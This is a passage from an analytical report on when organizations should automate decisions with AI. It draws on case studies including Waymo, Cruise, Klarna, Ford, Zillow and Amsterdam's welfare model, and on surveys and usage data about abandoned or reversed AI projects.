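Waymo's human benchmark excludes freeways, so its crash figures are no evidence about freeway driving, where it has had to cut back service. Potter recounts in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the company paused freeway rides in May 2026 over its cars' handling of construction zones. Its recall report in June described more than a dozen cases of cars entering closed freeway work zones. Waymo changed the software and resumed freeway service later that year. On 5 November, three of its cars entered the same active closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another car tried to pass police vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280.

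California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways starting 11 November, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety" (*California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, Paoletto, 2026). Waymo then stopped freeway rides in its other markets and recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026).

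Nobody was hurt in the Highway 101 incident, but it is a small example of the shared failures that Xu and colleagues model, because every Waymo car with the same software may make the same mistake.

A deployer that plans to stop a fault quickly once it appears is also assuming that the first repair will work. Waymo's cars had been passing school buses that had stopped with their lights flashing, and the company finished installing a software fix on 17 November 2025. But the school district in Austin recorded more violations in January and March 2026, according to Changing Lanes' *Robotaxi Companies Must Always Pay*, an essay in a transport newsletter. NHTSA opened an inquiry into the fix on 6 November 2026 because most of the reported incidents happened after it, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. The fix was incomplete, though it may still have helped, since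 Waymo drove about 100 million miles in the first half of 2026, compared with 171 million in all the years before.

Waymo kept driving on streets but stopped driving on freeways, which amounts to a reject option for a type of road instead of a single case. This does fairly little harm to the service, because a car can usually reach the same address by slower roads.

### Who pays, and why Cruise closed

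According to Changing Lanes, Waymo accepts liability for its driving system in every market, including Austin and Atlanta, where Uber manages the fleet. The newsletter argues that regulators should treat this as a signal, because a company will agree to pay for its system's failures only if it trusts the system, and will agree if it does. The argument is plausible, but accepting liability is easier for a company with a parent as rich as Alphabet. A small firm might trust its system just as much but be unable to make the promise credible.

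The California Code of Regulations requires a manufacturer to show that it can pay at least $5 million in damages before it operates autonomous vehicles on public roads. In August 2025 a court held Tesla responsible for about $243 million over a single crash in Florida that killed one person and severely injured another. That case involved a driver-assistance system and a driver who was supposed to be watching the road, and $200 million of the total was punitive damages. A company that held only the Californian minimum could have paid about 2% of the $243 million. Shavell describes this shortfall in firms too small to pay for the harm they can cause.

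Cruise, General Motors' driverless-taxi company, never recovered from one severe crash. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over while she was trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. Three weeks later, California's DMV suspended Cruise's permits and accused the company of withholding information about the dragging. Cruise took its driverless cars off the road nationwide, and General Motors stopped funding the service in December 2024.

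Compensation and fines came to less than 0.2% of the more than $10 billion in operating losses that General Motors had by then accumulated on Cruise. Changing Lanes puts the settlement with the pedestrian at $8 million to $12 million and the state fine at $112,500, and federal penalties added about $2 million. Changing Lanes blames Cruise's lack of candour with the DMV. That and the existing losses probably both mattered, and there is no way to know whether General Motors would have kept funding Cruise if Cruise had shown regulators everything on the first day.

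Cruise's closure is also poor evidence that its cars were more dangerous than human drivers. IIHS counted 50 crashes involving Cruise vehicles that a human driver would probably have reported to the police, but it couldn't calculate a crash rate because only Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage.

For a deployer that needs a regulator's permission, the tail loss therefore includes the value of the whole business, which may far exceed its tail liability. A liability policy would have covered the settlement but would not have protected the permits. In the claims example, the $20 million loss should include what the insurer would lose if its regulator ordered it to stop automated decisions for a year.

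### Loosening review in stages

Few deployers can collect hundreds of millions of miles of evidence before they decide how much to supervise a system. Utah is trying a method for prescriptions that needs less evidence up front. In a state-approved pilot that began on 5 October 2026, an AI from Nolla Health can prescribe acne treatment without a doctor's visit (*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, Becker's Hospital Review, 2026). A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, a physician reviews each decision afterward. After that, physicians check a weekly sample.

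Nolla and the state knew beforehand that they wanted to avoid the price and delay of a visit for a common and usually mild condition. They didn't know the AI's error rate on real patients, and the stages are a way to measure it. If each review takes three minutes, reviewing all 500 patients takes only 25 hours of a physician's time.

If the physician finds no errors in the first 100 prescriptions, the error rate is probably below 3%, and after 500 without an error it is probably below 0.6%. Those limits triple if physicians notice only a third of the errors, as in the experiment with AI-drafted messages. Rare harms could still go undetected, since a reaction that affects one patient in 10,000 has only a 5% chance of appearing among 500 patients.

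The pilot deals with rare harms mainly by restricting the AI to a short list of treatments that patients apply to the skin. This excludes isotretinoin, an acne drug taken by mouth that can cause severe birth defects. The restriction works even if the AI is confidently wrong and the reviewer is tired, because it reduces the size of the worst loss instead of its probability. It also makes review after the fact more reasonable, since using the wrong cream for a few days rarely does lasting damage.

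The pilot moves from one stage to the next based on the number of patients. It would be safer to base the move on errors, for instance by starting the second stage at the 101st patient only if physicians have changed no more than two of the first 100 prescriptions. The pilot is two months old, so its results can't yet settle whether the loosening is wise. For now, the reasons to attempt it are a low tail cost and a high abstention cost. Going back would be easy because Utah's physicians still prescribe acne treatment every day.

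### Klarna's return to human agents

In February 2024, the Swedish payments company Klarna announced that an assistant built with OpenAI had handled 2.3 million customer conversations in its first month, two-thirds of the company's customer-service chats. Klarna said the assistant did the work of 700 full-time agents, resolved requests in under two minutes instead of eleven, and satisfied customers as well as human agents did. The company expected it to add $40 million to profits that year.

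In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had given too much weight to cost and that service quality had suffered. Klarna began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a human.

Klarna kept the assistant, although many headlines described the change as a reversal. In November 2025 Klarna said the assistant was doing the work of 853 agents, more than at launch. Klarna moved from a system that kept customers away from human agents towards partial deferral, in which the customer can decide when to bring in a person. This is a sensible fix if customers notice problems that the assistant doesn't detect, such as an answer that is correct but useless.

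Error cost decided the matter, though a kind that is hard to see in a company's accounts. A wrong answer from a chatbot can lead to a small award of damages, as in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, but a frustrated customer usually just leaves. Klarna's own figures, 2.3 million conversations a month and a saving of $40 million a year, work out to about $1.45 saved per conversation. Its revenue in 2024 was roughly $30 per active customer, so the saving would be gone if about one automated conversation in 20 lost it a year of a customer's revenue.

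Klarna published average customer satisfaction, which can stay level while customers with difficult problems do much worse. It knew its labour saving to the nearest million dollars within a month, whereas any loss of customers would take a year or more to appear. The correction was cheap because Klarna bought much of its customer service from outside firms and hadn't eliminated the workforce it needed to hire from.

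### Ford's missing engineers

In June 2026, Ford executives told reporters that the company had relied too much on automation to solve its quality problems. Kumar Galhotra, the chief operating officer, told Bloomberg that Ford "had been relying more and more on automated quality systems" and was "not getting the desired results", as quoted in Solis's *Ford Values Human Expertise Over Machines*. Ford has since brought in about 350 veteran engineers, whom it calls "gray beards".

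Reports differ on who these engineers are. Solis writes that Ford rehired over 350 of them, and MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Ford Rehires 350 Engineers After Finding AI Alone Wasn't Enough* makes the same claim in its headline, though its text describes the hires as "new or rehires". DesignRush's *Ford Rehires 350 Engineers After AI Misses Quality Marks* adds that some were promoted. The more careful accounts, one in Fortune (2026) and one by Bloomberg that SupplyChainBrain republished as *Ford’s AI Hiccups Lead Carmaker to Rehire ‘Gray Beard’ Engineers*, describe 350 hires over three years. Some were former Ford employees ("many", according to Bloomberg) and others came from suppliers. So Ford hired about 350 people, an unknown share of them former employees, and did not dismiss 350 engineers, replace them with AI and then ask them all to return.

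Ford's automation is also broader than the word "inspection" suggests. MENA TECH's *Ford Uses Two Different AI Systems for Quality Control in Its Factories* describes tools that check whether workers have fitted the right trim and connected every plug, one of them using smartphone images at more than 700 stations. But Charles Poon, Ford's vice president of vehicle hardware engineering, was talking about design when he said Ford had "mistakenly" thought that it could get a high-quality product by introducing AI and feeding it the company's design requirements (Quartz, 2026). Cameras that check for loose connectors can't detect design errors, such as a connector placed in the wrong position.

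Ford knew its quality problems had cost billions of dollars, but it seems to have overlooked how much of its knowledge about preventing them existed only in the heads of experienced staff. Some of the most experienced engineers left before Ford could use what they knew to improve the automated systems. Rodríguez Arias and colleagues want organizations to count this kind of lost know-how before they automate, and Ford's case supports their argument better than their stylized job profiles do.

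Ford still uses AI. The returning specialists rebuilt the tools to flag defects before parts reach the assembly line, and the company added more than 100,000 automated software tests. Ford then ranked first among mainstream brands in JD Power's June 2026 survey of initial quality. That ranking doesn't separate the effect of the engineers from that of the better tools. The survey also covers only the first 90 days of ownership, while many recalls come years later.

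The engineers are probably still worth their pay. If each costs Ford $200,000 a year, all 350 cost $70 million, so they would pay for themselves by preventing $70 million a year in defect costs, which is 7% of $1 billion. The cost of errors was the deciding factor in this case, and it was high partly because the people who could have reduced it had left.

### Zillow's house purchases

The property website Zillow lost far more, and more quickly. From 2018 it bought houses directly from owners, renovated them and sold them, using an algorithm to estimate what each would sell for. In early 2021 it began to use its published estimate, the Zestimate, as an initial cash offer on some homes. People still inspected the houses, but the *Wall Street Journal* reported in November 2021 that Zillow had limited how far its pricing staff could question the algorithm's values as it tried to buy faster.

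In the third quarter of 2021 Zillow bought 9,680 homes, more than twice as many as in the previous quarter, and sold 3,032. On 2 November it announced that it would close its home-buying business and cut about a quarter of its staff, around 2,000 people. It wrote down the homes it held by $304 million, or roughly $31,000 a home, because it had paid more than it now expected to sell them for. The business lost $881 million over the year.

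Zillow had already published a median error of about 7% for the Zestimate on homes that were not for sale, but two features of its business made that figure a poor guide to its losses.

First, owners chose which offers to accept. Suppose the algorithm is 5% too high on half of the homes and 5% too low on the other half, so its errors average zero. If owners are three times as likely to accept the high offers, Zillow overpays for three-quarters of the homes it buys, and its average overpayment across all purchases is 2.5%. On a $400,000 home that is $10,000, a large part of a thin trading margin. A test on all homes would not reveal this, because it would include the offers that owners refused.

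The second feature is that Zillow had to predict prices several months ahead. If the market slows, the forecast is too high for every home in a city at once, so buying more homes there doesn't average out the error. Zillow's chief executive, Rich Barton, gave this as the reason for stopping. The company could have kept trying to improve the forecasts, but he judged that the swings in profit would be too large for its balance sheet as the business grew. He based the decision on tail cost and didn't claim that the average purchase would always lose money.

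The algorithm was only partly to blame. Zillow was also short of workers to renovate houses, so it held the houses for longer. Its competitor Opendoor stayed in the business and lost about $1.4 billion in 2022, when the housing market turned. Anyone who buys thousands of houses with borrowed money is exposed to the housing market, whether a person or an algorithm sets the prices. Automation contributed by letting Zillow buy faster. A team of human buyers could hardly have more than doubled its purchases in three months, so it would have owned fewer homes when the forecasts went wrong.

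### Amsterdam's pilot

The city of Amsterdam found the faults in its Smart Check system before they could do much damage. The model scored welfare applications and flagged those that an investigator should examine for mistakes or fraud. It was a form of partial deferral, and the model couldn't refuse anyone's payment by itself.

The Dutch national tax office had wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare-benefit fraud, partly by using a risk-scoring system, and the government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. Amsterdam therefore knew the tail loss from recent history and had reason to be careful. It used an interpretable model with 15 inputs, left out nationality and gender, paid for outside advice and consulted a council of welfare recipients, which objected to the project.

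MIT Technology Review and Lighthouse Reports, which had unusual access to the project, described the results in 2025. The first version wrongly flagged people with a migration background more often than others. The city reweighted the training data, and the difference largely disappeared in tests. In a three-month pilot on real applications in 2023, however, the model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals and women. It also sent more people to investigators than caseworkers did, but was no better at finding applications that needed correction. The city dropped the model when the pilot ended.

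The city's case for stopping Smart Check doesn't depend on which definition of fairness is right. The model was supposed to reduce investigations and catch more mistakes, but it did neither. With no savings to offset its costs, even a small risk of another benefits scandal was too much to accept. In the yearly comparison, Smart Check increased review cost, left error cost roughly unchanged and added tail liability.

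The project took years and about €500,000. Returning to caseworkers cost almost nothing more, since they had never stopped doing the job. But this did not rid Amsterdam of bias. The model had learned from earlier investigations, and the people who decided whom to investigate may have treated groups unequally too. The city accepted any errors they make as an abstention cost, even if that was the smaller risk.

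### Foreseeing the error and paying to go back

| System | Cost that mattered most | Who could still do the work | Cost of going back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, city streets | Low error cost | Ordinary taxi drivers | Still in use |
| Waymo, freeways | A fault shared by the fleet | Ordinary taxi drivers | Slower trips |
| Cruise | Loss of permits after one crash | Ordinary taxi drivers | Most of over $10 billion in losses, never recovered |
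| Utah's acne pilot | High abstention cost, limited tail | Physicians | Low |
| Klarna | Lost quality of service | Outside agents | More hours of human service |
| Ford | Defects and lost know-how | Too few experienced engineers | About 350 hires over three years |
| Zillow | Price errors shared by many homes | Nobody, as the task ended | Much of an $881 million loss |
| Amsterdam | No improvement on caseworkers | Caseworkers | About €500,000 already spent |

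Because most failures look foreseeable in hindsight, a fairer test is whether the deployer already had a figure or an event that should have changed its decision. Waymo had such evidence when its cars entered a freeway closure in November 2026, since its own recall report had described the same fault in June. Zillow knew that its estimates were often wrong by several per cent, but its published error rate couldn't show how large the error would be when thousands of forecasts were wrong in the same direction. Klarna had only averages. Cruise could have tested how its car behaved after a collision, although its testers might not have thought to include a pedestrian under the car. Of these deployers, only Amsterdam measured the decisive error before committing itself, which it could do because it compared the model with caseworkers on live applications.

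Having people available who could do the work mattered at least as much as foresight. Klarna and Amsterdam could change course quickly because people were still doing the work. Ford needed three years, and managed it that fast only because retired and departed engineers were still alive, willing to help and reasonably up to date. A company that discovers the same mistake after fifteen years may find nobody qualified to hire.

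The yearly comparison in the claims example leaves out this cost of going back. Partial deferral there saves $120,000 a year, mostly by cutting $750,000 of examiner time. Suppose the insurer dismisses those examiners, then has to withdraw the system, and recruiting and training replacements takes three months and costs 30% of a year's pay, or $225,000. The remaining examiners can handle about 37,500 ordinary claims a year, so about 15,600 claims pile up during those three months. If each delayed claim costs $20 in complaints and late-payment interest, the backlog adds about $312,000. The reversal costs nearly $540,000 in total, or four and a half years of savings. Even a 20% chance of reversal has an expected cost of about $107,000, almost all of the first year's savings.

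Keeping even a tenth of the surplus examiners as a precaution would cost $75,000 a year, more than 60% of what partial deferral saves. The insurer could instead reduce its staff only as people leave. If a fifth of its examiners leave each year, the payroll is $240,000 lower by the end of the first year, about a third of the planned reduction, and partial deferral loses money until the rest of the surplus examiners have gone. A project with a thin margin may therefore be worth doing only if the insurer gives up its ability to undo it, which is a good reason to decline or at least wait for a system that saves more. If a project saved $1 million a year, the insurer could easily afford to keep a few examiners practiced at the work.

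Reversing a pilot costs little because the organization is still paying people to do the work, which is also why a pilot saves nothing. An insurer that regards this expense as waste will be tempted to cut staff as soon as the first results look good. Klarna announced its savings after one month, which is long enough to measure ordinary errors but far too short to reveal a rare fault.

### Which cases become known

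All of these systems made the news, so they are unrepresentative. Newspapers are more likely to report that a carmaker hired back its old engineers than that a company saved 7% by automating its invoices. Suppose 1,000 organizations automate a task and 100 of them later reverse the decision. If newspapers report a fifth of the reversals and 1% of the successes, readers see 20 reversals and 9 successes. Reversals then make up over two-thirds of the published cases, although the true share is a tenth.

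Published results can also be biased in favor of automation, because companies announce savings early, often when they are seeking investors or selling the same technology, and have little reason to publish disappointing results. Klarna's February 2024 figures, for example, were self-reported. Outsiders still can't tell whether Cruise's cars had a good or bad crash record apart from one terrible incident. This bias doesn't necessarily cancel out the opposite one.

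Systems that nobody built are even less well documented. Lists of cases will not include an insurer that considered automation, found the large loss too uncertain and kept its examiners, or one that refused a system that would have served its customers better. The record therefore contains almost no examples of organizations declining too often. Dermatology patients who wait months for an appointment are harmed by some decision of that sort, but news reports don't link their wait to a system that a hospital didn't buy.

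For these reasons, nobody can use famous cases to estimate how often automation fails or whether careful deployers do better than hasty ones. The cases are more useful for finding costs missing from a cost model. It would be easy to omit the loss of Cruise's permits, the tendency of owners to accept Zillow's offers only when they were generous, and the knowledge Ford lost when its engineers left, yet each was large enough to change the decision.

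Calculating a failure rate requires a count of successes as well as failures. US law requires companies to report driverless-car crashes but not the miles driven, so IIHS could calculate a crash rate only for the company that voluntarily reported its mileage. No comparable reporting duty exists for customer service or insurance claims. Surveys of rehiring start from a list of employers rather than from news reports, but they depend on managers being willing to admit a mistake.

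## How organizations decide: surveys, interviews and usage data

In *To Build or Not to Build?*, Chappidi and Singh (2026) looked for abandoned AI projects, including some that never made the news, by searching a public database of AI incidents and surveying people who build AI systems.

### Why organizations abandon AI projects

Chappidi and Singh first read about 160 academic papers, industry reports and news articles, and sorted the reasons they found into six kinds. Ethical concerns include discrimination, loss of privacy and lost jobs. Stakeholder feedback means objections from employees, users, experts or the public that themselves influenced the decision. Development problems range from missing data to poor performance. Organizational dynamics include changing priorities and weak support from leaders. Resource constraints are shortages of money, computing power, time or skill. Legal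 concerns include data protection, liability and compliance with AI regulation.

They then searched the AIAAIC Repository, a crowdsourced record of AI incidents and controversies. Of its 2,109 entries in October 2025, 91 described a system that an organization had abandoned. In their survey, 28 practitioners gave usable answers and reported 12 abandoned projects, 5 that went ahead although the respondent thought they should have stopped, and 23 that seemed justified.

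The table combines the 12 abandoned projects with the 5 that respondents wanted to stop. A project can have several reasons. A range means that the paper's text and its own table give different counts.

| Kind of reason | Incident database (91 cases) | Practitioner survey (17 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical concerns | 81 | 3 |
| Stakeholder feedback | 45–48 | 8 |
| Legal concerns | 37–38 | 1 |
| Development problems | 23–26 | 14 |
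| Resource constraints | 4 | 9 |
| Organizational dynamics | 3–10 | 9 |

The two samples disagree mainly because they collected cases differently. People add a system to an incident database because it has harmed or alarmed someone, so a case almost has to raise an ethical concern to be included. The system also has to be visible, and organizations had already deployed 85% of the 91 systems before abandoning them. A project that fails because nobody can label the data harms no one and never appears in the database. Practitioners know about such projects, and many of their projects stopped before deployment. They may know less about what lawyers or directors discussed, which could partly explain why only one of their cases involved legal concerns.

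The survey's 28 respondents are far too few to establish how common each reason is. Even if the 17 cases were a random sample, 14 out of 17 would be compatible with a true share from about 57% to 96%, and 1 out of 17 with a share of up to 29%. But the respondents were volunteers from professional networks, and in five cases the organization had not abandoned anything. The survey is decent evidence that projects end for mundane reasons that incident databases miss, but it can't be used to rank those reasons.

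An organization that abandons a project may still automate the task. In three cases the organization found it cheaper or easier to outsource development, so a bought system may now be doing the work. Other respondents expected to revive their projects when they had more time or staff. Chappidi and Singh excluded many incident cases because the organization had brought the system back, sometimes in another city or with one feature removed.

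Most respondents reported no formal process for deciding whether to build a system. Two of the projects lacked reliable records of the right answers but continued until model training, because their teams either noticed the problem late or carried on despite it. In both cases, checking early whether anyone could measure the system's errors might have avoided most of the work.

### Pressure to start and pressure to stop

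Kawakami and colleagues used interviews and design exercises to study how US public agencies decide whether to create or adopt AI tools. According to Chappidi and Singh, the team found that pressure from outside organizations was a critical influence. The team also found a disconnect between the concerns of frontline workers and those of people with more power in the agency. Frontline workers are likely to know how long a case takes to check and which mistakes reviewers miss, so a manager who doesn't hear from them has to guess both.

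Johnson and colleagues studied outside pressure to abandon algorithms, using 40 public cases in which organizations did so, mostly after deployment and because of actual or possible harm. Campaigns against these systems tended to follow the same six-stage process. Because every case ended in abandonment, the study can't show how often such campaigns fail. It also leaves out systems that organizations dropped because they were too expensive or didn't work.

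Clients and senior managers can push for an AI system before it exists, but critics usually need to see one before they can object. One of Chappidi and Singh's respondents, who worked on extracting details from leases, warned that the AI might make things up, but the client wanted an AI solution first. The pressure to stop is therefore probably weakest before deployment, when stopping costs least.

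### Why firms say they do not use AI

National statistics offices survey many more organizations, but in less detail. Eurostat's *The use of artificial intelligence (AI) technologies in the European Union* (2026) reports that the share of EU firms with at least ten employees using AI rose from 8.1% in 2023 to 20% in 2025. Eurostat also asks firms that considered AI but don't use it for their reasons. AI Council at BCCI's *Why companies that considered AI decided against it*, published by an advisory body to the Bulgarian Chamber of Commerce and Industry, gives these figures from Eurostat's database:

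| Reason for not using AI | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of relevant expertise | 70.9% | 70.3% |
| Unclear legal consequences | 52.5% | 53.6% |
| Concerns about data protection and privacy | 48.8% | 52.7% |
| AI is not useful for the firm | 20.7% | 17.8% |

Legal uncertainty was a reason for not using AI at about 6% of the European firms surveyed, or roughly half of the 11.1% that had considered AI but don't use it. Another 20% used AI, so most of the firms without it, roughly 69% of the total, had never considered it. The figures don't include reasons for that. They also exclude the financial sector, so the insurer in the claims example would not be included.

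The same confusion can make cost look unimportant. Euronews (2026) reports that only 5.67% of firms with 50 to 249 employees gave cost-related reasons. That figure appears to be a share of all firms of that size, and it is nearly three times the 2.09% that, on the same basis, said AI wasn't useful. Half of the smaller firms that the OECD surveyed named a shortage of skills as their main barrier, 40% pointed to maintenance costs and 26% couldn't understand the digital regulations that applied to them, according to The Next Web's *Why EU business AI adoption is rising and still not catching up*.

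"Unclear legal consequences" might mean fear of a large damages claim, which is tail liability, or uncertainty about what the law permits. Firms have had good reason to be uncertain about the law. The European Parliament and Council adopted a postponement of the AI Act's high-risk duties in June 2026, but the AI Council at BCCI notes that the change was not yet in force on 22 July, eleven days before the original deadline.

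Economists at the Census Bureau reported in 2024 that the most common reason US firms gave for not using AI was that it didn't apply to their business. In Europe, few firms said AI wasn't useful. These findings don't necessarily conflict, because Eurostat's percentages leave out firms that never considered AI, and those are the firms most likely to say it doesn't apply to them. Some of them may be right, but others may never have checked. AI use in the bureau's business survey rose from 3.7% of firms in the autumn of 2023 to 9.7% in early August 2025, according to *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025).

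AI use has since grown quickly in some countries. In Germany it rose from 26% of firms in 2025 to 37% in 2026, according to *Mehr als jedes dritte Unternehmen nutzt 2026 künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), a press release from the national statistics office, Destatis. Statistics Finland's *Of enterprises 55 per cent used artificial intelligence technologies in 2026* (2026) reports a rise of 17 percentage points in a year. On those figures, the share of Finnish firms without AI fell by more than a quarter. If a lack of expertise held back many of the new adopters in 2025, that obstacle did not last, perhaps because the tools became easier to use.

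These surveys, however, measure only whether a firm uses AI. A bakery that drafts advertisements with a chatbot and an insurer that lets software deny claims both count as users. A rise in use therefore doesn't show that more firms would pass the yearly cost comparison for a task where errors are expensive.

### Fixed costs or more opportunities?

Large firms are much more likely than small ones to use AI. In the EU in 2025, 17% of firms with 10 to 49 employees used it, compared with 30% of those with 50 to 249 and 55% of those with 250 or more. Fixed costs would produce this pattern, as they do in Li and colleagues' model of visual tasks.

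But the pattern could also arise if cost per case were the same everywhere. Suppose every task has a 2% chance of being suitable for AI, whatever the size of the firm. A firm with nine tasks has a 17% chance of using AI for at least one task, and a firm with 40 has a 55% chance. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to ask firms of different sizes about the same task.

### What usage data show about price

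Appel and colleagues used data from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to classify a million exchanges from August 2025 in which businesses' own software sent requests to Claude. These customers pay by the amount of text Claude reads and writes, so longer tasks usually cost more. The more expensive tasks were also more common. Tasks typical of computing and mathematical jobs cost over 50% more than sales tasks, yet they made up 44% of the exchanges.

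Coding differs from sales in many ways besides price. Claude is good at coding, and the files it needs are often already in one place. When Appel and colleagues controlled for the broad type of occupation and for how people work with Claude on each task, the relationship between cost and use reversed. Tasks that cost 1% more were used 0.29% less, which implies about 18% less use when the cost doubles. They call this analysis preliminary and conclude that cost matters less than what the model can do and how much value the automation creates.

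This conclusion is plausible for Claude's fee, but the fee is only a small part of the cost of automating. In the claims example, computing accounts for $50,000 of the $1.68 million that partial deferral costs each year, so a 10% rise in the price of computing would add only $5,000. An insurer would hardly react to that, whether it had calculated all of its costs or none of them. A weak response to the fee therefore doesn't show whether firms count the costs of errors and review.

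The comparison also doesn't show what would happen if Anthropic changed its prices, because tasks that cost more in these data are usually longer, and longer tasks are often more complex and valuable. Appel and colleagues also treat whether customers would leave for a cheaper competitor as a separate question. The data contain nothing from firms that declined to use Claude because checking its work would have cost too much.

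About 77% of the exchanges followed what Appel and colleagues call an automation pattern, in which the customer mostly hands over a whole task. The exchanges don't record whether a person checked the output before it took effect, so 77% is not necessarily the share that was fully automated.

The exchanges do suggest a cost beyond the fee. Customers gave Claude much longer inputs for complex tasks, and across tasks, 1% more input was associated with only 0.38% more output. A firm whose knowledge is scattered across old files and employees' memories may have to collect it before Claude can do such work. Collecting it could cost far more than running the model, and the need to do so may be part of what European firms mean by a lack of expertise.

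### Workers whom employers asked to return

Surveys about rehiring may show how often firms automate too much. In October 2026 SHL, which sells staff assessment tests, published a survey of employed adults in the United States and Britain. Joshua Hong's *Fortune* article *‘AI rebounding’* (2026) reports that 19.1% of the American respondents, and 16% of respondents across both countries, said their employer had replaced them with AI and later asked them to return.

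The American figure can't be right as a share of the workforce. About 160 million people work in the United States, so 19.1% would be around 30 million. Employers attributed 54,836 announced job cuts to AI in 2025 and 121,401 in the first ten months of 2026, according to a count Hong also cites. Many cuts are never announced, but 30 million is more than 150 times the total for both periods. Some respondents may have counted a change in their duties as being replaced, or answered carelessly. The headline of Hong's article makes the figure harder to interpret, because it refers to nearly 20% of workers replaced by AI, whereas SHL's percentage is of all American respondents.

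SmarterArticles' *AI Rebounding* (2026), a blog essay, gives the sample as 1,029 Americans and 1,007 Britons and lists further limits. Workers may not know why they lost their jobs, those invited to return may not have been rehired, and SHL benefits if employers assess their staff more carefully. The sample also includes only employed people, so it misses anyone who lost a job to AI and is still out of work.

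Of the respondents who said their employer had asked them back, 51% wanted a substantial pay rise and 42% wanted written guarantees of job security. If many of them misunderstood the question about being asked back, these percentages are doubtful too, but the demand for higher pay is believable. If the claims insurer had to pay 10% more to restore the $750,000 of examiner time it had cut, it would spend an extra $75,000 a year, on top of the one-time cost of reversing the decision.

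The staffing firm Robert Half asked US hiring managers instead. According to Hong, 32% of those whose organizations had cut jobs because of AI said they later reinstated the same or similar roles. This is more believable than SHL's figure because it covers only organizations that made such cuts, though Robert Half also profits when firms hire. Of the managers who reinstated roles, 40% said the work needed knowledge or context that AI couldn't replace, and 38% said it needed more human oversight and quality control than they had expected. But 39% cited growing business demand, which can lead a firm to hire even if its automation worked as planned.

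### Calculation, rules of thumb or pressure

The reasons organizations give match the four costs only loosely. Poor performance is an error cost, and it appears among the development problems in both of Chappidi and Singh's samples. Legal uncertainty and data protection may partly reflect tail liability. But the most common reason in Eurostat's survey, a lack of expertise, is mostly a fixed cost of having the system. A firm without the necessary staff may never get far enough to estimate the system's error rate.

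Organizations mostly don't mention review cost until after deployment, when managers find that the work needs more oversight than they expected. This cost can be large. In another Robert Half survey, Canadian workers who used generative AI said they spent 33% of their task time checking and refining the result, according to HCAMag's *How can employers gain trust of workers rehired after AI layoffs?*. Organizations also leave out abstention cost, partly because researchers ask them why they don't use AI, which doesn't prompt them to mention the backlog or human errors that result from not using it.

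None of these studies observed an organization adding up all four costs before deciding. Some firms compare part of the total and find, for example, that buying a system is cheaper than building one. Rodríguez Arias and colleagues' protocol at Santander shows that a bank's researchers can design a fuller procedure, but not that other organizations follow one. Most of the evidence fits a simpler rule, where organizations drop a project if the team can't get it to work or can't afford to build it.

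Pressure from leaders can override even that rule. SmarterArticles reports that an analyst at the research firm Gartner told *Computerworld* that more than half of Gartner's large business clients had received a target for savings through AI. This is a second-hand remark about one firm's clients, so the share is uncertain. A savings target is a bad starting point for the decision because it includes the labour saved but not the errors, which someone else has to discover. Pressure from rivals and vendors may matter as much, but these surveys don't measure it.

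A rule of thumb can be good enough when little money is at stake or one option is much better. A $30,000 audit would make no sense for a task that could save only $20,000 a year. If automation would save $1 million a year and the worst plausible error would cost little, a rough estimate would be enough. But the claims insurer's margin is so thin that a manager who relied on a good demonstration, a savings target or a general distrust of AI could not tell which side of the break-even point the insurer was on.
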